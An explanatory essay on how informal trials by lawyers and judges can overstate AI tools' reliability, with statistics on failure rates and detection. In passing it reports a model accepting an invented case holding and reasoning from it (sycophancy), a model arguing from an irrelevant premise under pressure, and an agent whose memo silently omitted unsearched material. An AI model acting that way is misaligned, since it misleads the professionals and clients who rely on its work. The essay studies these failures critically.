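# Why professionals' head-to-head trials can overstate how reliable AI tools are

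## What a head-to-head trial measures and what reliability means

A head-to-head trial compares an AI tool's work with a professional's on the same task. Many lawyers, judges and doctors first evaluate these tools this way. Suppose a lawyer has already written a memo on whether a client can recover a deposit. She gives the same question to an AI tool, compares its memo with her own, finds it as good as hers and rather better organised, and buys the tool.

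She has treated three questions as one: whether the tool's work is good on average, how often it fails badly, and whether she would notice when it does. One good memo is some evidence of average quality, but much weaker evidence about the failure rate, which is the share of outputs with an error serious enough to harm a client, patient or court that relied on them. It is almost no evidence about whether she would notice a failure, because a memo with an error she missed looks the same to her as a memo with no error.

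She may still have been right to buy the tool. AI now matches or beats professionals on many tasks, professionals also make errors, and a quick trial may well lead to the right decision. The question is how far a trial like hers can support a judgment about reliability.

### Self-tests, blind comparisons and answer keys

The lawyer ran a self-test, an informal head-to-head trial that a practitioner sets up and judges, usually knowing which work is the AI's. In a blind comparison, the judges do not know who or what produced each piece of work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a large blind comparison run at OpenAI. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations supplied tasks, and other experts in the same occupation received the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work to rank. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The main result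 of such a trial is a win rate, the share of comparisons in which judges prefer the AI's work.

Blinding is a matter of degree. Patwardhan and colleagues warned that style could give a model away, and one model, Grok, occasionally referred to itself by name. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a small experiment in which health professionals read replies to patients, half written by doctors and half by a GPT model. They recognised the model's replies 73% of the time and the doctors' 50%. Judges also disagree with one another. In GDPval, two experts judging the same work agreed 71% of the time, so a different lawyer might easily have preferred the other memo.

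A trial can be scored by preference or against an answer key, a set of correct answers established independently of the tool. Professionals can take the same test, and their score under stated conditions is the human baseline. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people and AI systems the same instructions, answer format and access to tools. Many published baselines fall short of that standard. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) lists small or convenience samples, different test items for people and models, and results with no statement of uncertainty. The lawyer's baseline has most of these faults, since it is one memo by one person, who then acted as judge.

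### Average quality, failure rate and detectability

Suppose judges compare legal memos from two AI tools with a professional's memos, a hundred times for each tool, and prefer each tool's memo sixty times. The first tool loses the other forty comparisons because its prose is dull. The second loses thirty-five for dull prose and five for misstating the governing law. Both tools win 60% of the time, but only the second would expose a client to serious harm in at least one matter in twenty. Its failure rate could be even higher, since judges may also have preferred some memos whose errors they missed.

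For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues asked further experts how bad GPT-5's deliverables were in the cases where it had lost to the human expert. The most common rating was acceptable but weaker than the human's work. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and about 3% were catastrophic, which included errors such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, so the catastrophic losses come to 2% of its work or a little less. Nobody graded its winning deliverables for severity, so this figure is not a failure rate.

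Engineers who certify aircraft or reactors do not treat reliability as an average in the first place. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, carried their approach over to AI agents, meaning models that take actions with software tools. They split reliability into four properties:

- consistency, or whether the agent does the same thing when it repeats a task;
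- robustness, or whether it copes with a rephrased request or a faulty tool;
- predictability, or whether its stated confidence matches its success;
- safety, by which they mean limited damage when it fails.

Their measure of consistency differs from accuracy. An agent attempts each task several times, and if it succeeds on a share *p* of the attempts, its score for that task is (2*p* − 1)². The score is 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. Suppose one agent always gets four tasks right and always gets a fifth wrong, while another succeeds on four attempts out of five at every task. Both are 80% accurate, but the first has a consistency of 1 and the second 0.36. A lawyer could learn not to give the first agent the fifth task. She would not know which of the second agent's attempts were wrong, and in a single trial she would most likely see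 it succeed.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that overall reliability improved only slightly, while accuracy improved much more. Recent models were better at judging how confident to be and broke the task's rules far less often, but their consistency stayed low. The tasks were web research and airline customer service, so the numbers do not transfer to legal or medical work. The distinction between accuracy and these aspects of reliability still applies there.

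Severity also has to be assessed separately, because average accuracy counts all failures alike. Most failures of AI agents are harmless and a few are catastrophic, as *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their overall score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would still score well on average. They also say the acceptable failure rate depends on supervision. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant if a person reviews its output, but still be unfit to work alone.

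That argument depends heavily on how well the user reviews the outputs. If a tool fails on a share *f* of its outputs and the user catches a share *d* of those failures, then a share *f* × (1 − *d*) of all outputs contain serious errors that the user misses. With a 5% failure rate, a user who catches 80% of failures lets through one bad output in a hundred, while a user who catches 20% lets through four.

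*For the record*, a review of speech technology for clinical notes, reports that checking by clinicians cut clinically significant errors in machine-generated notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also warns that omissions are hard to spot, since the reader has to recognise what is absent. A legal memo that leaves out the controlling case can read as smoothly as one that includes it. This is why verification, which means checking an output against its sources, is different from reading the output and judging it sound.

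### How a fluent false citation arises

A hallucination is AI output that presents a false statement as true or cites a source that does not support its claim. The best-known kind in law is the fabricated citation, which refers to a case, statute or quotation that does not exist. Fabricated citations led to sanctions in *Mata v. Avianca*.

A language model writes by repeatedly picking a likely next piece of text. It learns what is likely during pretraining, when developers fit it to an enormous body of writing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) showed that pretraining leads to errors even when everything in that writing is true. The proof relies on the fact that a model that gives higher probability to true statements than to false ones can also be used to sort the two. Where the training text gives no basis for sorting them, the model will therefore write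 false statements, at a rate of roughly twice its sorting error or more.

Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a model will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong right after pretraining.

A case citation combines a regular format with arbitrary details. The format (two parties, a volume, a reporter, a page, a court, a year) is easy to learn because it recurs in countless documents. But the link between an obscure case and its particular numbers is arbitrary and may hardly appear in the training text, so an AI tool can produce a perfectly formatted citation with the wrong details. Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a plausible but incorrect title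 and the wrong year (2002, 2005 and 2007 instead of 2001).

Pretraining is probably not the whole explanation. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, found no statistical reason for models to invent facts that appear more than once in the training text, and gave references to books and articles as an example. The later paper attributes much of the problem to how developers score their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing always gives a higher average score.

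Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, which makes guessing worthwhile only when confidence exceeds *t*. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. A lawyer filing a brief works under something like this rule, because an invented case hurts her far more than a gap in the argument.

### What retrieval changes, and why a real citation can fail

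In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system first fetches documents, and the model then writes its answer from them. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, compare it to an open-book exam. Without RAG, a model asked for the year of an obscure court decision may produce a realistic year from a vague internal record. With RAG, software looks up the case in a legal database and gives the model what it finds along with the question. This reduces hallucination, but the legal research tools the researchers tested in 2024 still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries.

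Errors can enter at either step. Retrieval usually looks for similar wording, which is a poor guide to legal relevance. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI, a research tool from LexisNexis, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It returned *Luther v. Locke*, a real case, but a Judge Brinkema wrote the opinion. The tool probably chose it because the short text repeats the word "judge" and the plaintiff is named William Luther. Retrieval also doesn't remove a model's tendency to guess, because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, ordinary scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

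The generation step can go wrong even when the tool has retrieved a legitimate document. In another answer, Lexis+ AI stated the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions and linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that no court had overturned. The test described in *Reynolds* came from an earlier decision, *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022, so the answer was wrong about the law even though the link worked.

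A correct statement can cite a source that doesn't support it. Magesh and colleagues give the example of a sentence that affirms the constitutional right to same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, the case that led to the police warning about suspects' rights. They call such an answer misgrounded and count it as a hallucination. Some vendors used "hallucination" more narrowly. A promise of "hallucination-free" linked citations can be true if every link opens a real case, even if the tool cites *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question.

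Of the two kinds of bad citation, an invented case is easier to catch, because a lawyer can look it up and find that it doesn't exist. If the case is real but doesn't support the claim, she has to read it, work out whether it binds her court and is still good law, and compare it with the sentence that cites it. Magesh and colleagues therefore consider unsupported citations potentially more dangerous than invented ones.

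A tool can also give sound advice with unreliable citations. *Evaluating Large Language Models and Retrieval-Augmented Generation Enhancement* describes a RAG system for nutrition advice whose answers always followed the medical guidelines, but some of its links led to pages that did not exist.

### What each kind of evidence can answer

No single kind of study can determine all three of average quality, failure rate and detectability. The table includes concordance, the share of cases in which a system's recommendation matches an expert panel's. It was the main measure in early studies of Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments.

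| Evidence | What it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Self-test | Whether the work looks good to this practitioner on these tasks | How often the tool fails, and what the practitioner missed |
| Blind comparison | Whether experts prefer the AI's work without knowing its origin | Whether the work they prefer contains serious errors |
| Test against an answer key | How often the tool is wrong on a chosen set of questions | Whether users would catch the errors |
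| Randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the tool | Whether professionals do better with the tool than without it | Rare failures, unless the trial is very large |
| Court records of fabricated citations | Whether such errors get past lawyers and into filings | The rate, since the records do not count sound filings or undetected errors |
| Concordance study | Whether the system agrees with a panel | Whether the panel was right, and whether patients benefit |

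### The work the tool would replace

Professionals also make mistakes, and a tool that fails on one memo in fifty may be an improvement on an associate who fails on one in twenty. On this view, the tool should be judged against the work it would replace, because demanding perfection would deny clients and patients something better than they get now. The objection is a good one, and the research does not always take it into account. Patwardhan and colleagues concede that their estimates of time and cost include expert review of the model's work but not of the human's, and ignore the chance that the human's work was poor too. Despite the errors they found, Magesh and colleagues think the legal tools can offer considerable value over keyword search, especially as a first step in research.

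*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. Raters often judged the drafts at least as good as clinicians' own replies. But in live pilots, clinicians edited nearly all the drafts they sent.

Taking the objection seriously means measuring the lawyer's reliability as well as the tool's. The lawyer's self-test could not do that because she used her own memo as the answer key. If the tool cited a recent case that she had overlooked, she may have marked it down for departing from her analysis. If both memos relied on the same overruled decision, she would have marked both correct. A fair comparison needs an independent answer key and enough memos from both the lawyer and the tool to count the bad ones. It also needs to measure how well the firm catches the mistakes in each, since a firm that is used to catching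 an associate's mistakes may be better or worse at catching a tool's.

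## Practitioners' own trials and their part in adoption

Practising lawyers and judges have run trials much like the one with the deposit memo, and some have published them. Some of the best known are by Adam Unikowsky, a lawyer at Jenner & Block who argues cases before the US Supreme Court and writes a newsletter about law. In 2024 he compared an AI model's rulings with the Court's, and in 2025 he compared a newer model's oral argument with his own. Each test convinced him that the model could do the professionals' job.

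### Thirty-seven Supreme Court cases

In June 2024 Unikowsky downloaded the briefs (the parties' written arguments) in the cases the Court had decided so far that term. He gave them to Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, and asked it to decide each case. *Claude 3 for SCOTUS?*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reproduces the main results. Claude reached the same outcome as the Court in 27 of 37 cases. Unikowsky said its rulings in the other ten were all reasonable, and he often found its analysis more persuasive than the Court's. He concluded that Claude could already serve as a justice, and that it was as accurate and insightful as a human law clerk and far more efficient.

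The model agreed with the Court in 27 of 37 cases, or 73%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 57% to 85%, so the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from a little more than half to about six in seven.

The score also needs a comparison with guessing, because the Court overturns most of the rulings it reviews. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Granted & Noted List* (2024) shows 38 opinions in argued cases up to June 14, the date of the latest decision Unikowsky is known to have included. The Court reversed or vacated the lower court's ruling in 26 of them and affirmed it in 11. In the other, *Campos-Chaves v. Garland*, it upheld one lower court and overturned another. Unikowsky counted 37 cases, one fewer than the list. Depending on which opinion he left out and how one scores *Campos-Chaves*, always predicting reversal would have been correct in 25 to 27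 of his cases. The rest of the term was similar. Ballotpedia's *Supreme Court cases, October term 2023-2024* counts 44 reversals in 62 cases, or 71%.

So Claude beat a rule that requires reading no briefs by at most two cases, and perhaps by none. Its total isn't enough to tell whether it was guessing. A model could score 27 by voting to reverse nearly every time. It could also score 27 by matching 19 of 26 reversals and 8 of 11 affirmances, which would be decent evidence of legal judgment.

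Specialised forecasters have similar accuracy. Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, puts the best earlier algorithms at about 70% of cases and the leading human crowd at 76% for the term that began in October 2024. His own model, trained on fifteen years of the Court's decisions, filings and oral arguments, predicted 82% of that term's cases correctly. These figures come from different terms than Claude's 73%, so the comparison is only rough.

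Agreement with the Court may also have been the wrong measure. Unikowsky asked Claude to decide the cases, and a good judge could well disagree with the majority in a case like *Campos-Chaves*, where the justices split five to four. In another mismatch, *DeVillier v. Texas*, the Court sent the case back on a narrow ground without answering the question it had agreed to hear. Unikowsky is right that such cases should not count as errors, but excusing them leaves the test without a fixed standard for correct answers. He counted Claude's rulings as correct when they matched the Court's, then assessed the others himself and found none unreasonable.

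His comparison with law clerks has less support because he measured the AI's agreement with the Court and had no human baseline. To get one, he would have needed clerks to decide the same cases from the same briefs.

### The argument in *Williams v. Reed*

A year later Unikowsky tested AI on a task he had done himself, which gave him a human performance to compare it with. In October 2024 he had argued *Williams v. Reed* for the petitioners, the side that asked the Court to review the case. *Automating oral argument*, from July 2025, describes how he gave Claude Opus 4 the briefs and key precedents, added a few tips on arguing before the Court, and had it answer the questions the justices had asked him. He then used voice software to speak the answers and spliced them into the Court's recording.

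He concluded that "a robot lawyer would be an above-average Supreme Court advocate". He found all of Claude's answers clear and responsive, and several included arguments he had not thought of. Claude missed the point of a question a few times, but he noted that people do too.

Several of his design choices affect how much weight the result can bear:

- He judged the answers himself, though he also published the transcript and audio so that readers could form their own view.
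- He knew which answers were Claude's.
- He dropped a couple of questions that made no sense after the answers Claude had given.
- He cleaned up the transcript a little and edited the audio.
- He tested one case, and it was one he had argued.

Nobody could ask Claude a follow-up question, which was a larger gap than the dropped questions. The justices had been responding to Unikowsky, so if one of Claude's answers was evasive or wrong, no justice pressed the point. Handling that pressure is a large part of oral argument, and this test mostly left it out.

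Unikowsky disclosed his edits, and his knowledge of the case put him in a good position to notice a wrong statement about its record. He reported no hallucinations and sensibly explained that an advocate is supposed to stay within the materials already before the court, and that models are fairly good at reporting what is in documents they have been given. However, he does not describe checking each answer against those documents, so he seems to be reporting only that he noticed no hallucinations.

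Unikowsky's wider claim relies on the argument that an AI that beats people on hard questions should also beat them on easy ones. He asked Claude for three ways in which the Twenty-First Amendment, which ended Prohibition, supported his side of a case that had nothing to do with alcohol. Claude produced three, and Unikowsky doubted that he could do better in six hours. He argued that a computer that beats people at multiplying 100-digit numbers also beats them at two-digit numbers, and that the same should be true of questions at oral argument. But a calculator uses the same procedure for both multiplications and gets the same result every time. Rabanser and colleagues tested language-model agents that often failed at a task on one attempt and completed it on another. A language model's success on a hard question is therefore weaker evidence that it will answer the next easy one correctly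 than a calculator's would be.

Claude at first resisted Unikowsky's question because the amendment was irrelevant, then answered when he insisted. Advocates need some of that flexibility, but a model that builds an argument on an irrelevant premise under pressure might also build one on a false premise.

### A false premise in *TikTok v. Garland*

Within weeks, *Elena Kagan Praises Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the legal news site Above the Law, noted that Claude had held its ground against a bad question in Unikowsky's test but warned that a judge could use flawed premises or invented facts to draw damaging answers from a model.

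In 2026 two Stanford researchers saw a model fail in this way. In *An AI Playground for the Courts*, Ho and Martin (2026) describe repeating Unikowsky's experiment for a conference of federal judges, using *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*, a case from the federal appeals court in Washington. The answers were again impressive. One question asked the government to explain why *Lamont*, a precedent on Americans' right to receive speech from abroad, did not defeat its position. The model's first answer included arguments that the government's lawyer had developed only after a judge pressed him repeatedly.

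Another question attributed a made-up ruling to *Holder*, a key case on how far courts should defer to Congress and the executive over national security. The model accepted the misstatement and reasoned from it. Ho and Martin call this sycophancy, the tendency of models to go along with what a user tells them. An advocate who accepts a false reading of a central precedent in court can give away part of the client's case.

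Unikowsky's test was unlikely to expose this weakness, because he used only questions that the justices had actually asked, and justices don't usually invent holdings. Finding the failure took a deliberate search. However, Ho and Martin report one instance, which shows that a recent model can fail in this way but doesn't show how often it does. No human advocate faced the same trick question, and an underprepared lawyer might also have fallen for it.

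Ho and Martin also had a model write questions that the judges might ask. They showed the conference one real question and one generated question, and the audience divided over which was which. Only a larger set of questions showed that the model gave each issue about the same share of questions as it had of the briefs. But judges often use oral argument to ask about what the parties avoided. The generated questions also stood alone, while real judges build on one another's questions.

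### Good memos with something missing

Ho and Martin's most instructive demonstration may be a research task. The federal Council on Environmental Quality had withdrawn its regulations under the National Environmental Policy Act. Ho and Martin asked an agent running on Claude Fable 5 whether members of the public had raised certain legal objections, and whether the council had answered them adequately. In 18 minutes the agent found the docket, which held 88,800 comments, and devised a way to search it. It downloaded and processed more than 500,000 words of comments and wrote a structured memo with quotations and page citations.

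Ho and Martin found the memo a "strikingly useful starting point". They then reviewed the agent's steps and saw that it had retrieved only the top ten results for each search. If an important objection appeared only in the Sierra Club's comment, and that comment did not rank in the top ten for any search, the memo would leave out the objection and nothing in it would show the gap.

The lawyer from the previous section would have trouble catching this even if she were careful. She could check every citation in the memo, and each might be correct. To find out what the agent never opened, she would have to read its search log or run her own searches.

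Schlegel, a judge, describes a similar problem in *The Tool Followed My Instructions. My Clerk Understood the Assignment*. He was trying out an AI research tool that draws on a database of real cases, and gave it a newly filed matter. His elaborate instructions required it to verify the parties' authorities, do its own research, summarise the record and build a timeline before drafting a neutral memo. The result looked to him like the work of a serious research attorney, with no obvious hallucinations. His law clerk then told him she thought the matter was moot, meaning that there was no longer a live dispute for the court to decide, and she was right.

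If the clerk had been away that day, Schlegel might well have recorded the trial as a success. He accepts that adding an instruction to check for mootness might help in the next such case, but replies that the clerk needed no such instruction. That seems right, though one memo and one good catch are not enough to establish how tools and clerks compare in general. Clerks also miss threshold issues, and people don't write essays about the days when the tool and the clerk both get it right.

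### From a newsletter to the Supreme Court

Justice Elena Kagan was among the readers of Unikowsky's experiments. In July 2025 she told a judicial conference that Claude had done "an exceptional job" on a very difficult issue under the Confrontation Clause, which gives criminal defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. According to Above the Law, she was discussing a post in which Unikowsky had used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to analyse *Smith v. Arizona* and to suggest new legal standards for such cases. Some accounts, including Ho and Martin's, instead connect her praise with *Williams v. Reed*, a civil rights case about state administrative procedures that did not involve the Confrontation Clause.

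The mix-up matters because it makes Kagan's remarks look like an endorsement of the robot advocate. She was assessing a written analysis of a problem she knew extremely well, having written the Court's opinion in *Smith*. Her judgment is good evidence about the quality of that analysis, but it is one expert's view of one piece of work, which Unikowsky had chosen to publish and which she knew a machine had written. She was more sceptical about whether Claude could argue better than she could, saying, "I kind of think I'm better than Claude."

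Unikowsky returned to the Court in March 2026 to argue an arbitration case. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, discussed one question from that argument alongside his work with Claude.

Other prominent lawyers have also reported successes. Neal Katyal, a former acting solicitor general, used an AI system to prepare for a Supreme Court argument. According to Ho and Martin, he said it had predicted several lines of questioning, including one question from Justice Amy Coney Barrett almost word for word. How impressive that is depends on how many questions the system predicted in all. One close match would be impressive among ten predictions, but much less so among several hundred.

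Judge Kevin Newsom, of a federal appeals court in Atlanta, described in a published 2024 concurrence how he had consulted ChatGPT about whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping". The case depended on the answer, and dictionaries had not settled it. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?* reports that he and his clerk tried ChatGPT more or less for fun. Newsom has argued that language models might help judges work out the ordinary meaning of legal texts.

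The research on that idea is mixed. Ho and Martin cite one experiment in which models did about as well as judges at predicting what most people take a phrase to mean, and other work in which the answers were extremely sensitive to the exact wording of the prompt. A judge who asks once and gets a sensible answer won't notice this sensitivity unless he rephrases the question several times and sees whether the answer changes.

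### How far adoption rests on such trials

The best survey evidence on judges only partly supports the explanation these stories suggest, which is that professionals adopt AI because they, or people they admire, have tried it and liked the result.

For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), Jaitley, Linna and colleagues emailed a random sample of 502 federal judges in December 2025 and received 112 responses. More than 60% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22% used one weekly or daily, and 38% had never used any of the listed tools. Because only 22% of the judges responded, the sample could lean towards those with strong feelings about AI, whether for or against.

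Unikowsky's published tests all used Claude, and Kagan had praised it five months before the survey. Yet only one of the 112 judges had used Claude for work, and only rarely. 38% had used the AI research features of Westlaw, the legal database, and 29% had used ChatGPT. Jaitley and colleagues suggest that familiarity with a vendor and perceived reliability may strongly influence which tools judges are willing to use. One judge wanted AI from Westlaw or its competitor Lexis because "I can trust them to find real cases". Several others said they were waiting for their courts to approve tools or provide access.

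So practitioners' well-known trials of AI tools seem to have had little direct effect on which tools federal judges use. The trials may still have made judges more willing to try AI in general, but the survey cannot show whether they did.

Trust in a familiar vendor isn't obviously a better basis for choosing a tool than an informal trial. In August 2026 Ho and Martin put the same question about open-meetings laws in ten states to Claude Fable 5 and to Westlaw's tool for comparing state laws. The Westlaw tool analysed a statute on municipal pension funding for Pennsylvania and gave no answer for Tennessee, although Tennessee has an open-meetings law. Claude also made mistakes, but Ho and Martin judged its answer substantially more complete and accurate for at least seven of the ten states. This was one query, judged by the people who ran it, so it has the same weaknesses as other informal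 trials, but it does show that a tool from an established legal publisher can get a simple question badly wrong.

None of the survey's eight main findings concerns how judges test a tool before they use it. A few of the free-text comments do, and two of those describe trials that went against AI. In one, a law clerk who had finished a memo for her judge was curious and asked an AI tool to write on the same question. Ten of the eleven cases it cited were fake. In the other, a judge let the clerks take part in a trial of CoCounsel, an AI assistant from Westlaw's owner. The team decided that the risks outweighed the benefits for case research and decisions, and the judge banned AI for those purposes.

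A third judge was keeping generative AI out of chambers until official testing finished, but was learning from a colleague who was trying it out. Arrangements like this are efficient, but they let one person's impressions influence judges who have seen none of the outputs. Several judges who allowed AI research required someone to verify the results independently. If staff follow such a rule, an overly favourable first impression does less harm.

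Judge Xavier Rodriguez, who co-wrote the survey, had an AI tool summarise evidence from a major trial over Texas election laws after his clerks and interns had spent weeks on the same job. beSpacific's *Law Clerk vs. AI?*, quoting Bloomberg Law, reports that only the human work would enter the court record and that Rodriguez planned to publish a comparison of quality and speed. This design is sensible because an error by the tool could not affect the parties. Two of California's largest courts have also been testing a tool, made by Learned Hand, that drafts orders and writes research memos. CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026) reports that the Los Angeles court began its pilot in February 2026.

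When an institution pilots a tool by asking users whether they liked it, or a law firm chooses one on its lawyers' feedback, it is collecting many self-tests. Combining them evens out personal taste but doesn't reveal errors that most of the users missed. An institution can learn more by having someone check a sample of outputs against the record, or by judging outputs blind, as the law firm Ashurst did in its trials.

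Columbia Journalism Review's *I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism* reports that many reporters choose tools by "vibe checks", or playing with them to get a feel for whether they are useful. Jeremy Merrill of the *Washington Post* used to spot-check tools for his data projects but decided this was inadequate because he could not tell whether a tool was 60% or 95% accurate.

The evidence that self-tests drive adoption is thin. It consists largely of anecdotes, and the published ones are probably not typical, because a clerk who finds ten fake cases has more to report than a judge who tries a research tool, finds it handy and keeps using it. The survey covers only federal judges, so it is a poor guide to how hospitals and law firms, which buy tools under different constraints, make their decisions. Many individuals probably start using AI after an informal trial of their own, but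 it is much less clear whether such trials determine what institutions buy.

### The case for trying a tool yourself

Self-tests have some advantages over more formal studies. They use the practitioner's own work, with its particular documents, local rules and awkward facts, while a published test may cover a different area of law or an earlier version of the product. The clerk who found the fake cases learned how that tool handled that question, which she could not have looked up. The test took her a few minutes because she had already written her own memo.

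A practitioner who has spent days with a file is often best able to see that an answer is subtly wrong, or that it contains a good argument everyone had overlooked, as Unikowsky found with *Williams v. Reed*. An outside grader with an hour per comparison may miss both the error and the argument.

Self-tests are especially good at exposing tools that fail often. One fake case proves that a tool can produce them, and ten fake cases out of eleven are enough reason to stop using it for research. A memo with no errors is much less informative, because of the arithmetic explained in the next section.

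Ho and Martin found serious problems, but they still want judges to experiment more. They think there is no substitute for watching an agent work, and that courts that ban AI will be less able to recognise its errors in lawyers' filings. They propose a secure system in which judges could put the same question to several models, inspect the sources and intermediate steps, and compare the results with conventional research and known outcomes. The system would record which model and version produced each answer, and courts would share the failures they found. Judges would still choose the test tasks themselves, but they could check some answers against known outcomes and see how the tool reached its results.

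### How a self-test can understate a tool

An informal trial can also make a tool look worse than it is, most simply because the tool has improved since the trial. In 2023 SCOTUSblog, a news site about the Supreme Court, quizzed ChatGPT on the Court and found a number of errors. When it repeated the quiz on a later version, some of the errors were gone. For example, the later version correctly stated that Donald Trump had appointed three justices in his first term, while the earlier one had said two. Unikowsky's result of 27 out of 37 likewise came from a model from early 2024, and is weak evidence about the models available at the end of 2026.

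A trial's result also depends on the tool and the instructions. The judge whose clerk found ten fake cases did not know which platform she had used. If it was a general chatbot answering from memory, the result is a fair warning about that chatbot but has almost no bearing on a research tool that retrieves real cases. Schlegel's memo might have flagged mootness if his instructions had mentioned it. When a practitioner tries a tool once, with a hasty prompt and without the relevant documents, the result partly reflects her inexperience with the tool.

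A trial can also count a tool's correct answers as errors. In a 2010 dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer listed, in a 43-page appendix, federal officials whom the president could remove only for cause. Ho and Martin describe giving the same task to STARA, a system for searching statutes that Ho's research group at Stanford developed. In under an hour, it found 93% of the officials on Breyer's list and at least eight more who plausibly met his criteria. Anyone using the list as an answer key would have marked those eight as mistakes. One of them was the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, whose protection from removal the Supreme Court struck down about a decade later. STARA missed some of the officials that Breyer's chambers had found, so the best list would have combined the two.

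Professional pride can also bias these trials against the AI tool. A lawyer who knows which memo is hers may forgive its faults more readily than the tool's, though someone enthusiastic about AI may do the opposite.

Mistaken rejections are also harder to correct than mistaken adoptions. A lawyer who adopts a tool keeps seeing its work and so has more chances to notice its errors, but a chambers that bans one after a disappointing trial may not find out that the tool has improved unless someone repeats the trial, as SCOTUSblog did with its quiz.

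## How much a short trial can show about failure rates

Suppose the lawyer with the deposit memo tries the AI tool on ten tasks instead of one and finds no serious error in any of its memos. The tool's failure rate could still be as high as one in four.

To see why, call the failure rate *p*. Assume for now that the tasks are typical of her work, that a failure on one task doesn't make a failure on another more likely, and that she notices every failure. The tool then gets through one task safely with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* tasks in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By the usual convention, she rules out any failure rate that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate she can't rule out satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so

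*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the same formula for small early trials of medical treatments, in which researchers may see no case of a side effect they are worried about.

A shortcut called the rule of three puts the limit at about 3/*n*. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule first appeared in the medical literature in 1975. Regulatory guidance now recommends it for estimating the frequency of a side effect discovered only after a drug went on sale.

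| Tasks with no failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | no use |
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

The lawyer needs about 300 tasks without a failure to rule out a failure rate above 1%. Even if Claude had agreed with the Supreme Court in all 37 of Unikowsky's cases, its true disagreement rate could still have been as high as 8%.

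Testing alone can't establish very low failure rates. Rabanser and colleagues note that US aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that would take three billion flight hours without such a failure. Engineers therefore also analyse how a system could fail. The US nuclear regulator, for example, models thousands of potential failure modes in reactors. Nobody can yet analyse a language model closely enough to work out how often it will invent a case, so we have to rely more on testing.

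### What ten clean tasks are worth

The 26% limit is the highest failure rate that fits the trial, but the lawyer's best guess should be much lower. If she started by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then after ten tasks without a failure she should put the chance of a failure on the next one at 1 in 12, or about 8%.

She probably knows more than that at the start. Suppose she has concluded from published tests that the tool fails on either 1% or 17% of tasks, and thinks the two equally likely. (The second figure is the lowest hallucination rate that Magesh and colleagues found among specialised legal research tools in 2024.) A tool with the lower rate would complete ten tasks without a failure 90% of the time, and one with the higher rate about 16% of the time. If she sees no failures in ten tasks, her confidence that she has the better tool should rise from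 50% to 85%. That is useful evidence from a morning's work, and it may justify using the tool for first drafts that she will check anyway, but there would still be about a 15% chance that the tool fails on one task in six.

A short trial can also make a tool look less reliable than it is. A tool that fails on only 1% of tasks has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in ten tasks. A lawyer who tries each tool on ten tasks and rejects any that makes a serious error will therefore reject about a tenth of the tools this reliable.

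### Failures the judge misses

The calculations so far assume that the lawyer notices every failure. If she notices only a share *d* of them, she sees failures at the rate *p* × *d*, and the chance that *n* tasks all look clean to her is (1 − *pd*)ⁿ. If she notices half the failures, a tool that fails 17% of the time appears to fail 8.5% of the time, and its chance of appearing to pass all ten tasks rises from 16% to 41%. In the example above, her confidence in the better tool should then rise only to 70%.

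The highest failure rate she can't rule out must also be divided by *d*, the share of failures she catches. If she catches half and sees none in ten tasks, she can't rule out a failure rate of up to 52%. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 600 tasks, instead of the 300 needed if she caught every failure. If she catches one failure in five, it would take about 1,500. If she catches none of the failures of some kind, such as omitted cases, no number of tasks will let her rule out a high rate of them.

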